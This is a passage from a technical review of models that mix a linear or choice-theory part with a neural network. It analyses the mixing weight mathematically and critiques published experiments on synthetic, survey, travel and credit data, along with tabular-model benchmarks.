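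The skip connections also give the training signal a direct route to the coefficients, so these can keep improving even if the residual layers stop learning. Wong and Farooq also use early stopping. However, the design would help the lender little, because there is only a single score for default. The residual layers could transform that score nonlinearly, but they could not make the effect of a large loan depend on income.

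### Why a weight between the ends can win

In the earlier example, an analyst could fit five coefficients and miss a nonlinear remainder with variance 0.1, or fit 60 coefficients and include it. Suppose the analyst fits both models and averages their scores. Because the features are uncorrelated, both models have the same five linear coefficients, so N = L + r, where r is the fitted remainder. Then

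(1 − λ)L + λ(L + r) = L + λr

Averaging the two models is therefore the same as keeping the linear model and shrinking the remainder. Statisticians have used both forms for decades. *A Semiparametric Approach to Dual Modeling* describes a method that mixes a simple fit and a flexible fit to the same data. It also describes a later method that fits a flexible model to the simple model's residuals, then adds a fraction of that fit to the simple one.

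Shrinking the remainder by λ leaves out a fraction 1 − λ of the true remainder, which adds (1 − λ)² · 0.1 to the error. It also multiplies the estimation error of the 55 extra coefficients by λ². The excess error is then

5/n + (1 − λ)² · 0.1 + λ² · 55/n

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ = 0.1 / (0.1 + 55/n)

| Examples (n) | Linear model (λ = 0) | Flexible model (λ = 1) | Best λ | Error at best λ |
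|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.125 | 0.300 | 0.27 | 0.098 |
| 550 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.50 | 0.059 |
| 2,000 | 0.103 | 0.030 | 0.78 | 0.024 |

The best mix beats both models in every row. In this setting, some intermediate weight always does, unless the remainder is zero or the sample is infinite. Near λ = 0, a small increase recovers some of the remainder and adds almost no estimation error, because that error grows with λ². Near λ = 1, a small decrease removes some estimation error and loses almost none of the remainder. The gain is largest when the two models are equally good and small when one is far better. With 20,000 examples, the best mix improves on the flexible model by less than 3%.

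The analyst does not know the variance of the remainder, and so cannot calculate the best λ exactly, but a rough value will do. At n = 200, any λ between 0 and 0.53 beats both models. The analyst can also estimate λ from the data with a formula that Stein and James developed around 1960:

λ = 1 − (55 − 2) / (n · S)

Here S is the sum of the squares of the 55 fitted coefficients, the noise has variance 1, and a negative result counts as zero. At n = 200, S averages 0.375, which gives λ of about 0.29. If the noise is normally distributed, using this estimate instead of the ideal weight adds at most 2/n to the error. The total error is then at most 0.108, lower than the linear model's 0.125.

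*Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (2023) connects this kind of shrinkage with stacking, which learns from data how to weight several fitted models. When each model contains the previous one, stacking in effect shrinks the differences between successive models, much as the James–Stein formula does. The formula is sure to help only if the larger model adds at least three coefficients.

### How joint training can cancel the weight

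The calculation above applies to models trained separately, with their predictions combined only afterward. Cheng and colleagues call this an ensemble. In joint training, the parts adjust to each other and to the weight. Guo and colleagues draw the same distinction and choose joint training.

The choice makes a large difference in the example. Suppose that at n = 200 the analyst fixes λ at 0.27 and then fits all the coefficients by least squares, with the weight already in the formula. Multiplying the remainder by 0.27 worsens the fit to the training data, so least squares makes the remainder's 55 coefficients 3.75 times as large. This restores the remainder to its full size, and the excess error is 0.300 instead of 0.098.

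An MLP can do the same, because its final step is a weighted sum. Multiplying the weights in that sum by 10 multiplies N(x) by 10, which exactly cancels a λ of 0.1. The model can therefore produce the same set of predictions for any λ strictly between 0 and 1. The exceptions are λ = 0, which removes the network, and λ = 1, which removes the linear part, though a slightly wider network could replace that part. If the model trains to the best fit without other limits, the mixing weight changes neither its approximation error nor its estimation error.

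The linear part can also change scale, so the data cannot determine λ in Guo and colleagues' model. The scores 0.9L + 0.1N and 0.5(1.8L) + 0.5(0.2N) are identical, so they give every applicant the same probability. But an analyst following their procedure would recommend a simple additive model in the first case, where λ is 0.1, and keep the mix in the second, where λ is 0.5. λ would be more informative if the analyst first scaled both parts to vary equally across applicants.

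Freezing the linear part does not prevent rescaling, because the network's output can still grow. Wang and colleagues report that sequential training with δ = 10⁻⁵ reduced the discounting model's log loss from 0.684 to 0.523. With so small a weight, the network's raw output must have reached at least the tens of thousands. In the prospect theory version, the choice model cannot be rescaled to offset 1 − δ because its formula has no free multiplier, so the weight does affect how much the choice model can contribute. A large best δ in that version may partly reflect the scale of the formula as well as gaps in the theory.

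### What gives the weight an effect

The weight restrains a jointly trained network if something else makes large parameters costly or hard to reach. One way is to add a penalty of μ times the sum of the squared output weights. A network that has to cancel a λ of 0.1 needs output weights 10 times as large, which makes the penalty 100 times as large. In the least-squares example, with the penalty on the 55 extra coefficients only, training multiplies the remainder by

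λ² / (λ² + μ)

At n = 200, λ = 0.5 with μ = 0.69 and λ = 0.1 with μ = 0.0275 both give the ideal factor of 0.27 and the same predictions. The analyst could therefore leave λ at 0.5 and adjust only the penalty.

A penalty on every layer makes λ less effective. In a rectifier network without constant terms, multiplying any layer by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so several layers can share the increase needed to cancel λ. If λ is 0.1, the output must grow tenfold. Three layers can achieve this by each growing by a factor of about 2.15, which raises the total penalty about fivefold instead of a hundredfold.

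A linear part is still useful when the network is penalized, because an ordinary penalty shrinks the linear pattern along with everything else. Suppose the five inputs in the example explain a variance of 1. At n = 200, shrinking all 60 coefficients equally, by the best possible amount, gives an excess error of 0.236, compared with 0.300 without shrinkage and 0.125 for the linear model. Shrinking only the 55 extra coefficients gives 0.098. The partly linear model's advantage in this example comes from leaving the linear part unpenalized, so that predictions shrink toward a linear score instead of toward zero.

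A short training run can have a similar effect. In gradient descent, λ multiplies both the gradient of each output weight and that weight's contribution to the score, so the network's contribution changes λ² times as fast as it would without the mixing weight. With λ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, the five linear coefficients in the example have nearly reached their final values after 310 steps, while the other 55 have covered only 27% of the distance. Stopping there gives the ideal amount of shrinkage at n = 200. After 3,000 steps, the 55 coefficients have covered 95% of the distance and the excess error has risen to 0.27. At λ = 0.5, the linear part and the network learn equally fast.

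Adam and similar methods divide each gradient by its typical size, which removes one of the two factors of λ. That may be why a δ of 10⁻⁵ did so little to restrain Wang and colleagues' networks over 5,000 iterations.

### The complexity bound

Wang and colleagues justify small values of δ with a theorem about estimation error. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit pure noise. The definition gives each of the n training cases a label εᵢ of +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin, and finds the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the labels. Rademacher complexity is the average agreement over all possible tosses:

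R(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

The more arbitrary labels a class can match, the more easily it will mistake noise for a pattern. For losses that do not change too steeply with the score, the expected estimation error is at most twice the complexity. Wang and colleagues show that for a mixed model this limit is

2 [(1 − λ) · R(linear part) + λ · R(network)]

The network usually has much the higher complexity, so reducing λ lowers the limit.

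For the network's complexity they use a result from Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*. For a rectifier network with d layers of weights,

R(network) ≤ B · (√(2d ln 2) + 1) · M₁M₂…M_d / √n

where B is the root-mean-square length of the input vectors and Mⱼ is an upper limit on the Frobenius norm of layer j, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Wang and colleagues print ln d where the original has d ln 2, which for three layers changes the factor in brackets only from 3.0 to 2.5.

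The bound does not depend on the number of units, but it does depend on the limits on the weights, and so does the argument for a small λ. If the product of the norms cannot exceed 100, then multiplying the network by 0.1 gives exactly the networks whose product cannot exceed 10. Reducing the mixing weight is therefore equivalent to tightening the norm limit. Without any limits, the network's complexity is infinite, because larger weights can scale up any agreement indefinitely. The bound is then infinite for every positive λ and gives no basis for choosing among them.

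Even with limits, the bound is too loose to help choose λ. Under a common method of setting random starting weights, the three layers of the lender's MLP have norms of about 8, 8 and 1.4, whose product is about 90. With 2,400 loans and five standardized attributes, the theorem guarantees an estimation error of at most about 25 for networks with norms of that size. That is far above the log loss of 0.69 that a lender would get by assigning every applicant a 50% risk.

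Golowich and colleagues call the assumption of a bounded product quite restrictive in practice, since the product doubles with each added layer of norm 2. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) removes the remaining factor of √d in most cases but still requires limits on the norms.

### Choosing the weight

Guo and colleagues let gradient descent on the training loss choose λ, but this loss favors the flexible part. In the least-squares example, with both models already fitted, the training error depends on λ only through

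(1 − λ)² · S

where S is again the sum of the squared fitted coefficients. The minimum is at λ = 1 for every sample, even if the true remainder is zero. At n = 200, moving λ from 0 to 1 reduces the average training error by 0.375 and raises the expected error on new cases by 0.175. The training loss rewards the closer fit even when the extra coefficients capture only noise.

In joint training, λ does not have to reach 1, because the network's output can grow to give the same fit at a lower λ. The final λ then depends on the starting values, the step size and the number of steps, so a moderate value is not evidence that training has found the right balance.

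For decision makers who need a readable model of complex data, Guo and colleagues suggest adding (1 − α)² to the loss, which is λ² in the notation used here. Given enough training steps, this penalty need not limit the network's contribution, because training can shrink λ and enlarge the network's output weights to compensate. For example, a lender who predicted the average default risk of 10% for everyone would have a mean squared error of 0.09, while the penalty at λ = 0.5 is 0.25. If training reduces λ to 0.01 and makes the output weights 50 times as large, the network contributes as much as before, but the penalty falls to 0.0001. In a short run, the smaller λ does slow the network's training.

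An alternative penalty, (2α − 1)², keeps λ near 0.5 to give the two parts equal weight. But equal weights do not guarantee that the parts have equal influence. If the network's output varies 10 times as much between applicants as the linear part's, the network largely determines who gets a loan.

A penalty on the network's own parameters avoids these problems, but the analyst has to choose its strength. Both this strength and λ can be chosen using validation data. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing δ on a validation set and measuring the result on a separate test set. Their own experiments use only training and test sets, because they aim to show how performance changes with δ. If the best of 26 weights is picked by its accuracy on the test set, that accuracy is likely to be somewhat too high, since one of the weights may have done well by luck.

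When the parts train jointly, the analyst has to choose λ, the penalty and the length of training together. With plain gradient descent, the network's progress depends roughly on λ² times the number of steps, so a λ that suits 250 steps would be about 4.5 times too large for 5,000. Each combination of settings requires a new training run. If the lender instead trains a linear model and a network separately, one run of each is enough. The lender can then compute both scores for the validation loans and try any number of weights in a few seconds, including 0 and 1. Because neither model is trained further, later training cannot cancel the effect of the best weight.

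## Experiments that vary the weight between the two parts

Guo and colleagues varied the mixing weight on synthetic data, and Wang and colleagues varied it on three surveys. Both found cases in which a mix predicted better than a network alone. However, Guo and colleagues may have trained their networks too briefly, and Wang and colleagues trained theirs too long without restraint, so neither set of experiments shows how a mix compares with a well-trained network.

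### Twenty weights on synthetic data

Guo and colleagues generated 250 items with three, five or ten attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and gave each item a hidden score. In the simplest data, the score was the sum of the attributes. In the next, every attribute had its own cubic curve and every pair of attributes interacted. In the most complex, the curves were polynomials of degree 15, and every possible group of attributes interacted. After adding noise to the scores, the researchers compared every pair of items, which gave 31,125 comparisons. The models had to predict which item in a pair had the higher score.

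They then fixed α, the weight on the linear part, at 20 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and trained a model at each value for 250 iterations of stochastic gradient descent. On the linear data, AUC tended to rise with α, though unevenly, and the best results came with α between 0.8 and 1.0 (λ between 0 and 0.2). On both kinds of nonlinear data, AUC tended to fall as α rose, with the pure network doing best and the purely additive model doing worst.

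Premise 4 requires an intermediate weight that beats both the purely additive model and the fully flexible network. No intermediate weight did so on the nonlinear data, and on the linear data the range of best weights includes the purely additive model. The experiment therefore supports the weaker claim that the best weight depends on how complex the data are.

Guo and colleagues concluded from this experiment that a network alone is usually not the best model in managerial practice. But 250 iterations may be very few. They do not say whether an iteration was one update on a batch of 64 comparisons or a full pass through the data. If it was one update, the whole run covered 16,000 comparisons, about half the data.

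In a short training run, α also controls how fast each part learns. Under plain gradient descent with α = 0.9, the linear part learns at 81% of its normal speed and the network at 1%. After a few hundred steps, the model may be little more than an additive one, even if the network could have learned more with longer training.

### The same data with a longer look at training

A companion experiment used the same three kinds of data but chose the number of iterations by cross-validation. Guo and colleagues split the training data into five parts, trained on four, used the fifth to check when the model had converged, and averaged the number of iterations over the five rounds. They also let training set α. These are some of the average AUCs on test data with three attributes, when half of the comparisons were for training:

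| | Linear | Cubic, with pairwise interactions | Degree 15, with all interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix, attributes only | 0.949 | 0.753 | 0.607 |
| MLP, attributes only | 0.969 | 0.787 | 0.710 |
| Mix, powers up to 10 | 0.986 | 0.775 | 0.690 |
| MLP, powers up to 10 | 0.999 | 0.795 | 0.728 |
| Additive model (cubic splines) | 0.983 | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.998 | 0.687 | 0.579 |

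The MLP beats the mix in every column, including the linear one. The full results for linear data cover 50 pairings of a mix and an MLP with the same inputs and amount of training data. The MLP has the higher AUC in 45, the mix in four, and one is a tie. Many of the gaps are small. The mix is also less stable, with a standard deviation over ten repetitions that is usually between 0.01 and 0.03, compared with about 0.001 for the MLP.

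A linear support vector machine, which fits a weighted sum by a different method from logistic regression, reached 0.998 on the linear data. The mix can represent every weighted sum that the support vector machine can produce, so approximation error does not explain the mix's lower score of 0.949. Estimation error is also an unlikely explanation, because the training data had 15,562 comparisons and almost no noise.

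The lack of noise is somewhat surprising because Guo and colleagues describe adding noise with a variance of 1 to each score. A sum of three attributes between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.25, so noise with a variance of 1 would decide most of the comparisons. Even a model with the true weights would have an AUC of about 0.70. A model with three coefficients cannot memorize the noise in 250 scores, so for the AUC to reach 0.998, the noise must have had a standard deviation of about 0.04 instead of 1, or been missing from the comparisons.

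That leaves optimization error as the most likely reason for the mix's lower score, and two other results support this explanation. Adding powers of the attributes raised the AUC of both the mix and the MLP on linear data. A linear pattern needs no powers, so the extra inputs probably helped by making the pattern faster to learn. Linear regression on the attributes alone scored 0.899, far below the support vector machine, although both produce weighted sums of the same three attributes. A gap that large must come from how Guo and colleagues fitted or scored the models.

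The fixed number of iterations explains why the network lost in the 20-weight experiment better than scarce data does. The network lost on linear data when training stopped at 250 iterations, but it usually won when cross-validation set the number of iterations, even when as few as half of the comparisons were used for training. This explanation is not certain, because the two experiments may also have differed in the optimization method.

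### Counting items instead of pairs

The 31,125 comparisons all follow from one ranking of 250 items, so they are not independent examples. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so the third comparison adds no information. Binary insertion sort, which inserts each item into a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range of possible positions, recovers the entire ranking from at most 1,745 well-chosen comparisons.

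Guo and colleagues describe the training sets as shares of the comparisons, from 50% to 90%, and don't mention splitting them by item. With a random half of the comparisons, each item appears about 124 times in the training data and about as often in the test data. The models were therefore predicting new pairings of items that were already in the training data. This may also be why Guo and colleagues found no clear relationship between training set size and AUC, since going from 50% to 90% adds 12,450 comparisons but no new items.

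A flexible network can benefit more from familiar items than a linear score can. The models receive only the differences between two items' attributes and between the powers of those attributes, but when the inputs include squares, a network can in principle work out the original values. If two items have values x and z on an attribute, dividing x² − z² by x − z gives x + z, and the sum and difference together give x and z. The network could then identify items and learn each one's place in the ranking, including the noise.

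Without squares, the differences leave out information that both the mix and the MLP need to model interactions. For example, an item with values of 0.9 on two attributes differs from one with 0.8 on both by 0.1 on each attribute. The differences are the same between an item with 0.2 on both and one with 0.1 on both. But the product of the two attributes differs by 0.17 in the first pair and 0.03 in the second.

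A stricter test would set aside 50 of the 250 items, train on the 19,900 comparisons among the other 200, and test on the 1,225 comparisons among the 50 new items. The 10,000 comparisons between old and new items would go unused. The network might do worse on such a test, so these experiments don't show whether 250 items are enough to train it.

### Universities, depression and bank customers

Guo and colleagues next tried to predict which of two universities has the better reputation among employers. The data cover 250 universities, which again gives 31,125 comparisons. The four attributes are links between employers and students, alumni outcomes, partnerships with employers and the graduate employment rate. With cubic curves, the AUC on test data was 0.73 for the MLP, 0.68 for the mix, 0.66 for an additive model with splines and 0.65 for logistic regression. The MLP also led with straight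 lines (0.70 against 0.64 for the mix) and with quadratic curves (0.71 against 0.68). All the models scored only slightly better on training data than on test data. This normally suggests little overfitting, but it is much weaker evidence if the same universities appear in both sets.

The depression data avoid this problem because each record is a separate person. They come from a 2014 survey of 17,696 American adults, most of them older. Guo and colleagues counted anyone who reported at least one symptom on a standard scale as being at risk. Their five attributes were age, years of education, length of longest marriage, out-of-pocket medical spending and body mass index. They trained on 90% of the records and averaged the results of 30 runs:

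| | Training AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| MLP | 0.698 | 0.668 |
| Additive model (splines) | 0.628 | 0.613 |
| Logistic regression | 0.621 | 0.593 |

These are the most favorable results for the mix in Guo and colleagues' real data. The MLP fits the training data better but predicts new cases no better, which is consistent with premise 3. The 0.001 difference on test data is negligible because, with about 1,770 test records, an AUC of this size varies by about 0.013 between samples by chance. The mix matches the MLP and clearly beats both additive models, so a clinic that wants readable curves would lose no accuracy by choosing it.

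Adding attributes helped more than mixing did. When Guo and colleagues added sex and smoking status to the network part, the mixed model's AUC rose to 0.675. It rose to 0.708 when they also added home care in the past two years and health problems that limited work. They don't report results for an MLP with these additions, so the two models can be compared only with five attributes.

In a final test, Guo and colleagues predicted whether a bank's customers would agree to a long-term deposit when the bank called them. They used 40,787 records with 48 attributes, putting the 11 numerical attributes into the linear part and all 48 into the network. The AUC averaged about 0.889 over 100 runs, which they describe as comparable to published results. They do not report results from their own MLP or linear model on these data.

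### Travel, gambles and delayed payments

Wang and colleagues used three surveys of choices between hypothetical options. The first, from Singapore, contains 8,418 choices between walking, taking a bus, sharing a ride, driving and using an autonomous vehicle. The other two, from Vietnam, contain 5,249 choices between two gambles and 5,340 choices between money now and more money later.

For each survey, the table shows accuracy (the share of test choices where the model gave the chosen option the highest probability), then log loss. The choice model is the theory alone. The value in brackets is δ, the network's weight in the mix. Wang and colleagues fitted the choice model first and then trained the network.

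| | Choice model | Mix | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, 3 layers | 50.6%, 1.254 | 57.0%, 1.237 (0.008) | 55.8%, 2.861 |
| Travel, 5 layers | 50.6%, 1.254 | 56.4%, 3.118 (0.008) | 55.3%, 4.175 |
| Gambles, 3 layers | 69.2%, 0.602 | 89.2%, 0.343 (0.9) | 88.3%, 0.353 |
| Gambles, 5 layers | 69.2%, 0.602 | 89.8%, 0.366 (0.9) | 89.0%, 0.368 |
| Delayed payments, 3 layers | 56.7%, 0.684 | 77.6%, 0.437 (0.05) | 71.2%, 0.909 |
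| Delayed payments, 5 layers | 56.7%, 0.684 | 75.4%, 0.445 (0.05) | 72.6%, 0.958 |

The mix is more accurate than both the choice model and the network in every row, though most of the gain is over the choice model. Wang and colleagues describe the improvement in prediction over networks as marginal, and emphasize interpretation and stability under small input changes more.

In the travel survey, the three-layer mix correctly predicts 1.2 percentage points more of the 1,648 test choices than the network does, or about 20 choices. Chance would produce a difference of roughly that size between two equally good models. Choosing the best of 26 values of δ on the test data may also have inflated the mix's accuracy. The mix's 6.4-point lead over the choice model is too large to explain this way.

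The travel networks have very poor log losses. Ignoring all the attributes and assigning every traveler the survey's overall shares, such as 45% for driving and 10% for walking, would give a log loss of about 1.41, compared with 2.861 for the three-layer network. That network picks the right option more often than the choice model, but it is so confident in its mistakes that its probabilities score worse than the overall shares. Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance*, explain that choice modelers need good probabilities as well as a most likely option for each person, because they usually want to forecast totals, such as how many people will take the bus. They also show that models with similar log-likelihoods can confuse different alternatives, so log loss alone is not enough to judge a model.

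Such overconfidence is unsurprising given the training procedure. Wang and colleagues trained every network for 5,000 iterations with batches of 100 examples, or about 99 passes through the 5,050 travel choices in the training data. They tried two depths and one width, and describe no early stopping or weight penalty. They deliberately kept tuning to a minimum to isolate the effect of δ, so their comparison does not show how much a mix improves on a network tuned and regularized in the usual way.

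Dividing all the network's utilities by the same number after training can make its probabilities less extreme without changing its accuracy. With a very large divisor, each of the five travel options gets a probability of about 20%, and the log loss is about 1.609. The best divisor gives a log loss no higher than this on the data used to choose it, so an analyst with a validation set could remove much of the excess loss without adding a choice model or retraining.

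A small δ did not reliably prevent overconfidence either. With five layers and δ = 0.008, the travel mix had a log loss of 3.118, more than twice that of the choice model. At δ = 0.05, its accuracy rose to 57.8%, but its log loss worsened to 3.342. Training both parts together worked better. With three layers and δ = 0.008, it gave an accuracy of 56.6% and a log loss of 1.150, the lowest that Wang and colleagues report for the travel data. This is the clearest sign in the survey that a mix can beat both of its parts on log loss, although Wang and colleagues favor a different training method.

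### How far the Vietnamese results can be trusted

In the gambling survey, the three-layer mix is 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the pure network, a difference of about nine of the 1,050 test choices. A nearly pure network gives a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs. At δ = 0.99, prospect theory has a weight of only 1%, and its formula cannot compensate for that small weight. Accuracy still differs from the pure network's by 0.3 points with three layers and 1.0 point with five, and the mix's lead is within that range.

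On the delayed-payment survey, the three-layer mix gets 6.4 percentage points more right than the network and has less than half the log loss, but this may be weaker evidence for the theory than it appears. The discounting formula on its own has a log loss of 0.684, barely better than the 0.693 from giving every option a 50% chance. Such a weak model seems unlikely to add so much information. The mix with δ = 0.99 also reaches 76.0% and a log loss of 0.444. A difference in how the pure network trained, perhaps just an unlucky run, is at least as plausible an explanation as the theory.

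Some people may also appear in both the training and test sets, as items do in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues give the size of the gambling survey as 6,335 in one place and 5,249 in another. These numbers equal 181 times 35 and 181 times 29, which would fit 181 people answering 35 questions each, with six questions later dropped. If Wang and colleagues split the choices at random, nearly everyone in the test set would also be in the training set.

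The models receive each person's age, schooling, income and distance to the nearest market, which together could identify most people in such a small group. A network could use these details to predict a person's answer from the same person's answers to similar questions. In prospect theory, they can only adjust the formula's three parameters. Part of the network's 19-point lead over the theory may therefore come from identifying individuals, and the lead might shrink for people who aren't in the training data.

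Wang and colleagues also tested the models by shifting each input slightly in the direction that would most increase the error. In the travel survey, shifts of more than 0.03 made the network less accurate than the choice model, and the mix lost less accuracy than the network. The same was true for delayed payments. For gambles, however, prospect theory lost accuracy faster than the network, because its formula is very sensitive to small changes in tiny probabilities. None of the models lost much accuracy with ordinary random noise. A linear part can therefore make a network's predictions more stable, but this matters most when somebody is trying to mislead the model.

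### When the network has trouble training

Wong and Farooq compared their residual choice model with MLPs on 60,365 trips that people in Montreal recorded with a phone app. They trained the models on 42,256 trips and checked the results on the rest. The MLPs had worse log-likelihoods than an ordinary choice model, while the residual models did better than both. With 16 layers, the residual model scored 28,086 on a measure that penalizes poor fit and extra parameters (lower is better), compared with 32,566 for the choice model and 34,902 for the MLP.

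The difficulty was in training the MLPs, not a shortage of data. Those with four or more layers trained erratically, and the two-layer MLP needed 400 iterations to reach its best log-likelihood, twice as many as the choice model. By then it had a lower error rate than the choice model. Wong and Farooq gave all the networks the same training settings and used no weight penalty or other regularization, to isolate the effect of the residual connections.

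Their MLP was also less flexible than the networks in the other experiments. It received seven utilities, one for each way to travel, instead of the original trip attributes, so it could not recover any interaction that the weighted sums had lost. The result shows that residual connections make a deep network easier to train, but it gives little evidence about how a well-trained network with all the inputs would compare.

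### A mix against tuned networks

Villarraga and Daziano (2025), in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice*, combined a linear choice model and networks in one model and compared it with fully connected networks, including some whose settings they chose by cross-validation. When a network is trained jointly with a linear model, its output can grow enough to cancel its mixing weight. To address this, they standardize the network's output to a fixed spread, multiply it by a separate scale parameter, and penalize that parameter. They criticize Wang and colleagues' design for leaving the two parts unscaled, so that the weight does not reflect each part's actual influence.

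They fit the linear part first, with the network frozen, and then train everything together. To make predictions, they average over many sets of parameters collected during training, which reduces the effect of any one unlucky set. They treat the fully connected network the same way.

Their simulation used 100 artificial data sets of each size. Some attributes affected utility linearly and others did not. The average accuracies on new data were:

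| Examples | Linear choice model | Mix | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72.52% | 70.97% | 69.99% |
| 10,000 | 72.91% | 79.00% | 78.02% |

The linear model performs best with 1,000 examples, although Villarraga and Daziano describe their own model as equal to or better than both alternatives at every sample size. With 10,000 examples, the linear model has barely improved and the two flexible models are well ahead, a reversal that the theory of estimation error predicts. A mix with the ideal weight would not have lost to the linear model at 1,000 examples, but Villarraga and Daziano used the same small weight penalty at both sizes, which was probably too weak for the smaller one.

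The mix beats the network by 0.98 percentage points at both dataset sizes. If this advantage came entirely from having less to estimate, it should shrink as the data grow. Some of the advantage may come from easier training, since only the mix starts from a fitted linear model. This part of the study did not tune either model's size or penalty, and tuning might widen or narrow the gap.

Villarraga and Daziano tuned the models on 3,277 commuting trips in New York, made by public transport, by car, on foot or by bicycle. With the penalty chosen by cross-validation, the network was 78.71% accurate and the partly linear model 78.15%. Without a penalty, the figures were 76.18% and 75.62%. Tuning therefore raised each model's accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, more than four times the difference between the models. If a fifth of the trips were in the test set, that difference would be about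 four trips, so the two models predict equally well for practical purposes.

Penalties that were too strong hurt the network far more than the mix. The network's accuracy fell to 35.02%, close to random guessing among three options, because a heavy penalty on all its weights removed the useful patterns along with the noise. The mix kept 76.75% accuracy under a heavy penalty on all its nonlinear parts, because its linear part was not penalized. An analyst who cannot tune carefully therefore has a reason to prefer the mix, even if a tuned network would match it.

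The gap between the mix and the network is much larger for a Swiss survey in which people chose between two train routes that differed in travel time, cost, frequency and number of changes. With a cross-validated penalty, the mix reached 79.27% and the network 53.34%. Without one, the mix reached 81.68% and the network 60.43%. Villarraga and Daziano cite an earlier model's 75.53% as the best previous result.

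The mix's apparent advantage here is the largest in any of these experiments, and tuning did not remove it, but something seems to have gone wrong in the network's training. A network that scores 53% on a choice between two routes has learned almost nothing, yet the pattern was not hard to find, because the mix still reached 81.58% when a heavy penalty suppressed its nonlinear parts. Cross-validation also led to a network seven points worse than one with no penalty. The results show that a mix can succeed where a standard network fails under the same general procedure, but not that 53% is the best a network can do on these data.

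Other recent comparisons also find modest differences between constrained and unconstrained models, and larger gains over simple linear ones. *DeepLogit* (2025) compares route-choice models, including a transformer, a type of neural network best known from language models. An unconstrained transformer was 83.6% accurate, compared with 82.9% for a version constrained to keep its choice coefficients interpretable and 75% for a standard linear choice model. The constraint lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, but the constrained model kept most of the gain over the linear one.

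*Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) uses five-fold cross-validation to compare a hybrid model with an MLP and a linear choice model. The linear model receives the same personal attributes and pairwise interactions as the hybrid, so it is a stronger baseline than a plain weighted sum. The three models differ less in accuracy than in what researchers can learn from them about people's choices. In decision aiding, Li, Zhang and Pedrycz likewise found their interpretable sorting models comparable to an MLP, but not clearly better.

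Tuning the penalty therefore did not change the outcome of either of Villarraga and Daziano's comparisons on real data. In New York the network performed about as well as the mix with or without it, and in Switzerland the network did far worse either way, apparently because its training failed. Researchers could repeat Wang and colleagues' experiment more fairly by choosing δ, the weight penalty and the training length without looking at the test data, and by keeping all of a person's choices in the same set. The travel surveys used in *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025), with 81,086 trips from London and 20,796 from Chicago, are large enough to run such a test at several sample sizes, including the lender's 3,000.

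## Whether small data sets still favour simpler models

Premise 3 is that the errors caused by limited data and training can outweigh what a network gains from its flexibility. The evidence for this depends heavily on which network the linear model is compared with. Linear models have beaten untuned networks. They seldom beat well-tuned ones at ranking or classifying cases, although they sometimes give better probabilities. Since 2023, lenders have also been able to use networks already trained on millions of artificial tables. On credit data, the best of these rank borrowers better than logistic regression does, even with only 750 records.

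### Networks that nobody tuned

A linear model beat a network on log loss in Wang and colleagues' travel survey, and on accuracy in Villarraga and Daziano's simulation with 1,000 examples. The networks in both comparisons had mostly fixed settings, so tuning those settings might have produced better networks.

Tuning can take a lot of computing. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 models on 51 real tables with at least 500 training rows each. For most models, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives. They tested each setting by eight-fold cross-validation, which trains eight copies of the model. They then averaged the predictions of several settings, using weights that worked well on the validation data. Tuning one network this way therefore takes 201 × 8 = 1,608 training runs for every training set.

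After all this, the two best networks, RealMLP and TabM, did at least as well as boosted trees, which were the usual choice for tabular data for years. A boosted-tree model, such as CatBoost, LightGBM or XGBoost, adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. RealMLP is an MLP with improved input scaling and with default settings that its developers tuned on other data sets. TabM imitates an average of many MLPs that share most of their parameters.

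The averaging mattered as much as the tuning. Without averaging, CatBoost came first, ahead of both networks. Averaging mainly reduces variance, so part of a single network's disadvantage on tabular data comes from variance that an analyst can remove by averaging, without adding a linear part.

Tuning is less reliable on smaller tables, because a poor setting can do well on a small validation set by luck. *Beyond IID* (2026) extends the TabArena approach to 142 tables, some with only 100 training rows. On tables with fewer than 500 training rows, every model did better on average when its settings were chosen by five rounds of five-fold cross-validation rather than one round of eight-fold cross-validation. A lender with 300 loans would have to use them to choose settings as well as estimate parameters, and a linear model has far fewer settings to choose.

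### Tuned networks

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares the macro F1 of logistic regression and a tuned MLP on seven data sets. The F1 score for a class is high if the model finds most of the class's members and rarely puts other cases in it. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

| Data set | Rows | Logistic regression | MLP |
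|---|---|---|---|
| Credit applicants | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.693 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.955 |
| Spam emails | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.945 |
| Gestures | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.632 |
| Departing bank customers | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.751 |
| Incomes | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.796 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.870 |

Logistic regression scores higher only on the credit applicants, the smallest data set. Its lead is 0.008, but scores in the study had standard deviations of up to 0.032 and each test set contained only 200 applicants, so the two models are effectively tied. A tie would still be a good reason for the lender to use the simpler model.

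The heavy loss on forest cover is not evidence about small data, because that table has over half a million rows. The car ratings are more informative, since theirs is the second-smallest table, yet the MLP's lead there is the largest of the seven. The table lists every combination of six attributes, and fixed rules produced the ratings, so the data have a strong pattern and no noise. Part of the gap may also come from how Elhadri and colleagues coded the attributes. If "low", "medium" and "high" become arbitrary numbers, a network can still use them properly but a weighted sum cannot.

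The MLP won on four of the five tables with at most 10,000 rows. It might have done better if it had been tuned only for accuracy, since it could then have been larger. Elhadri and colleagues chose the design with the smallest last layer because they wanted to build a readable model from it.

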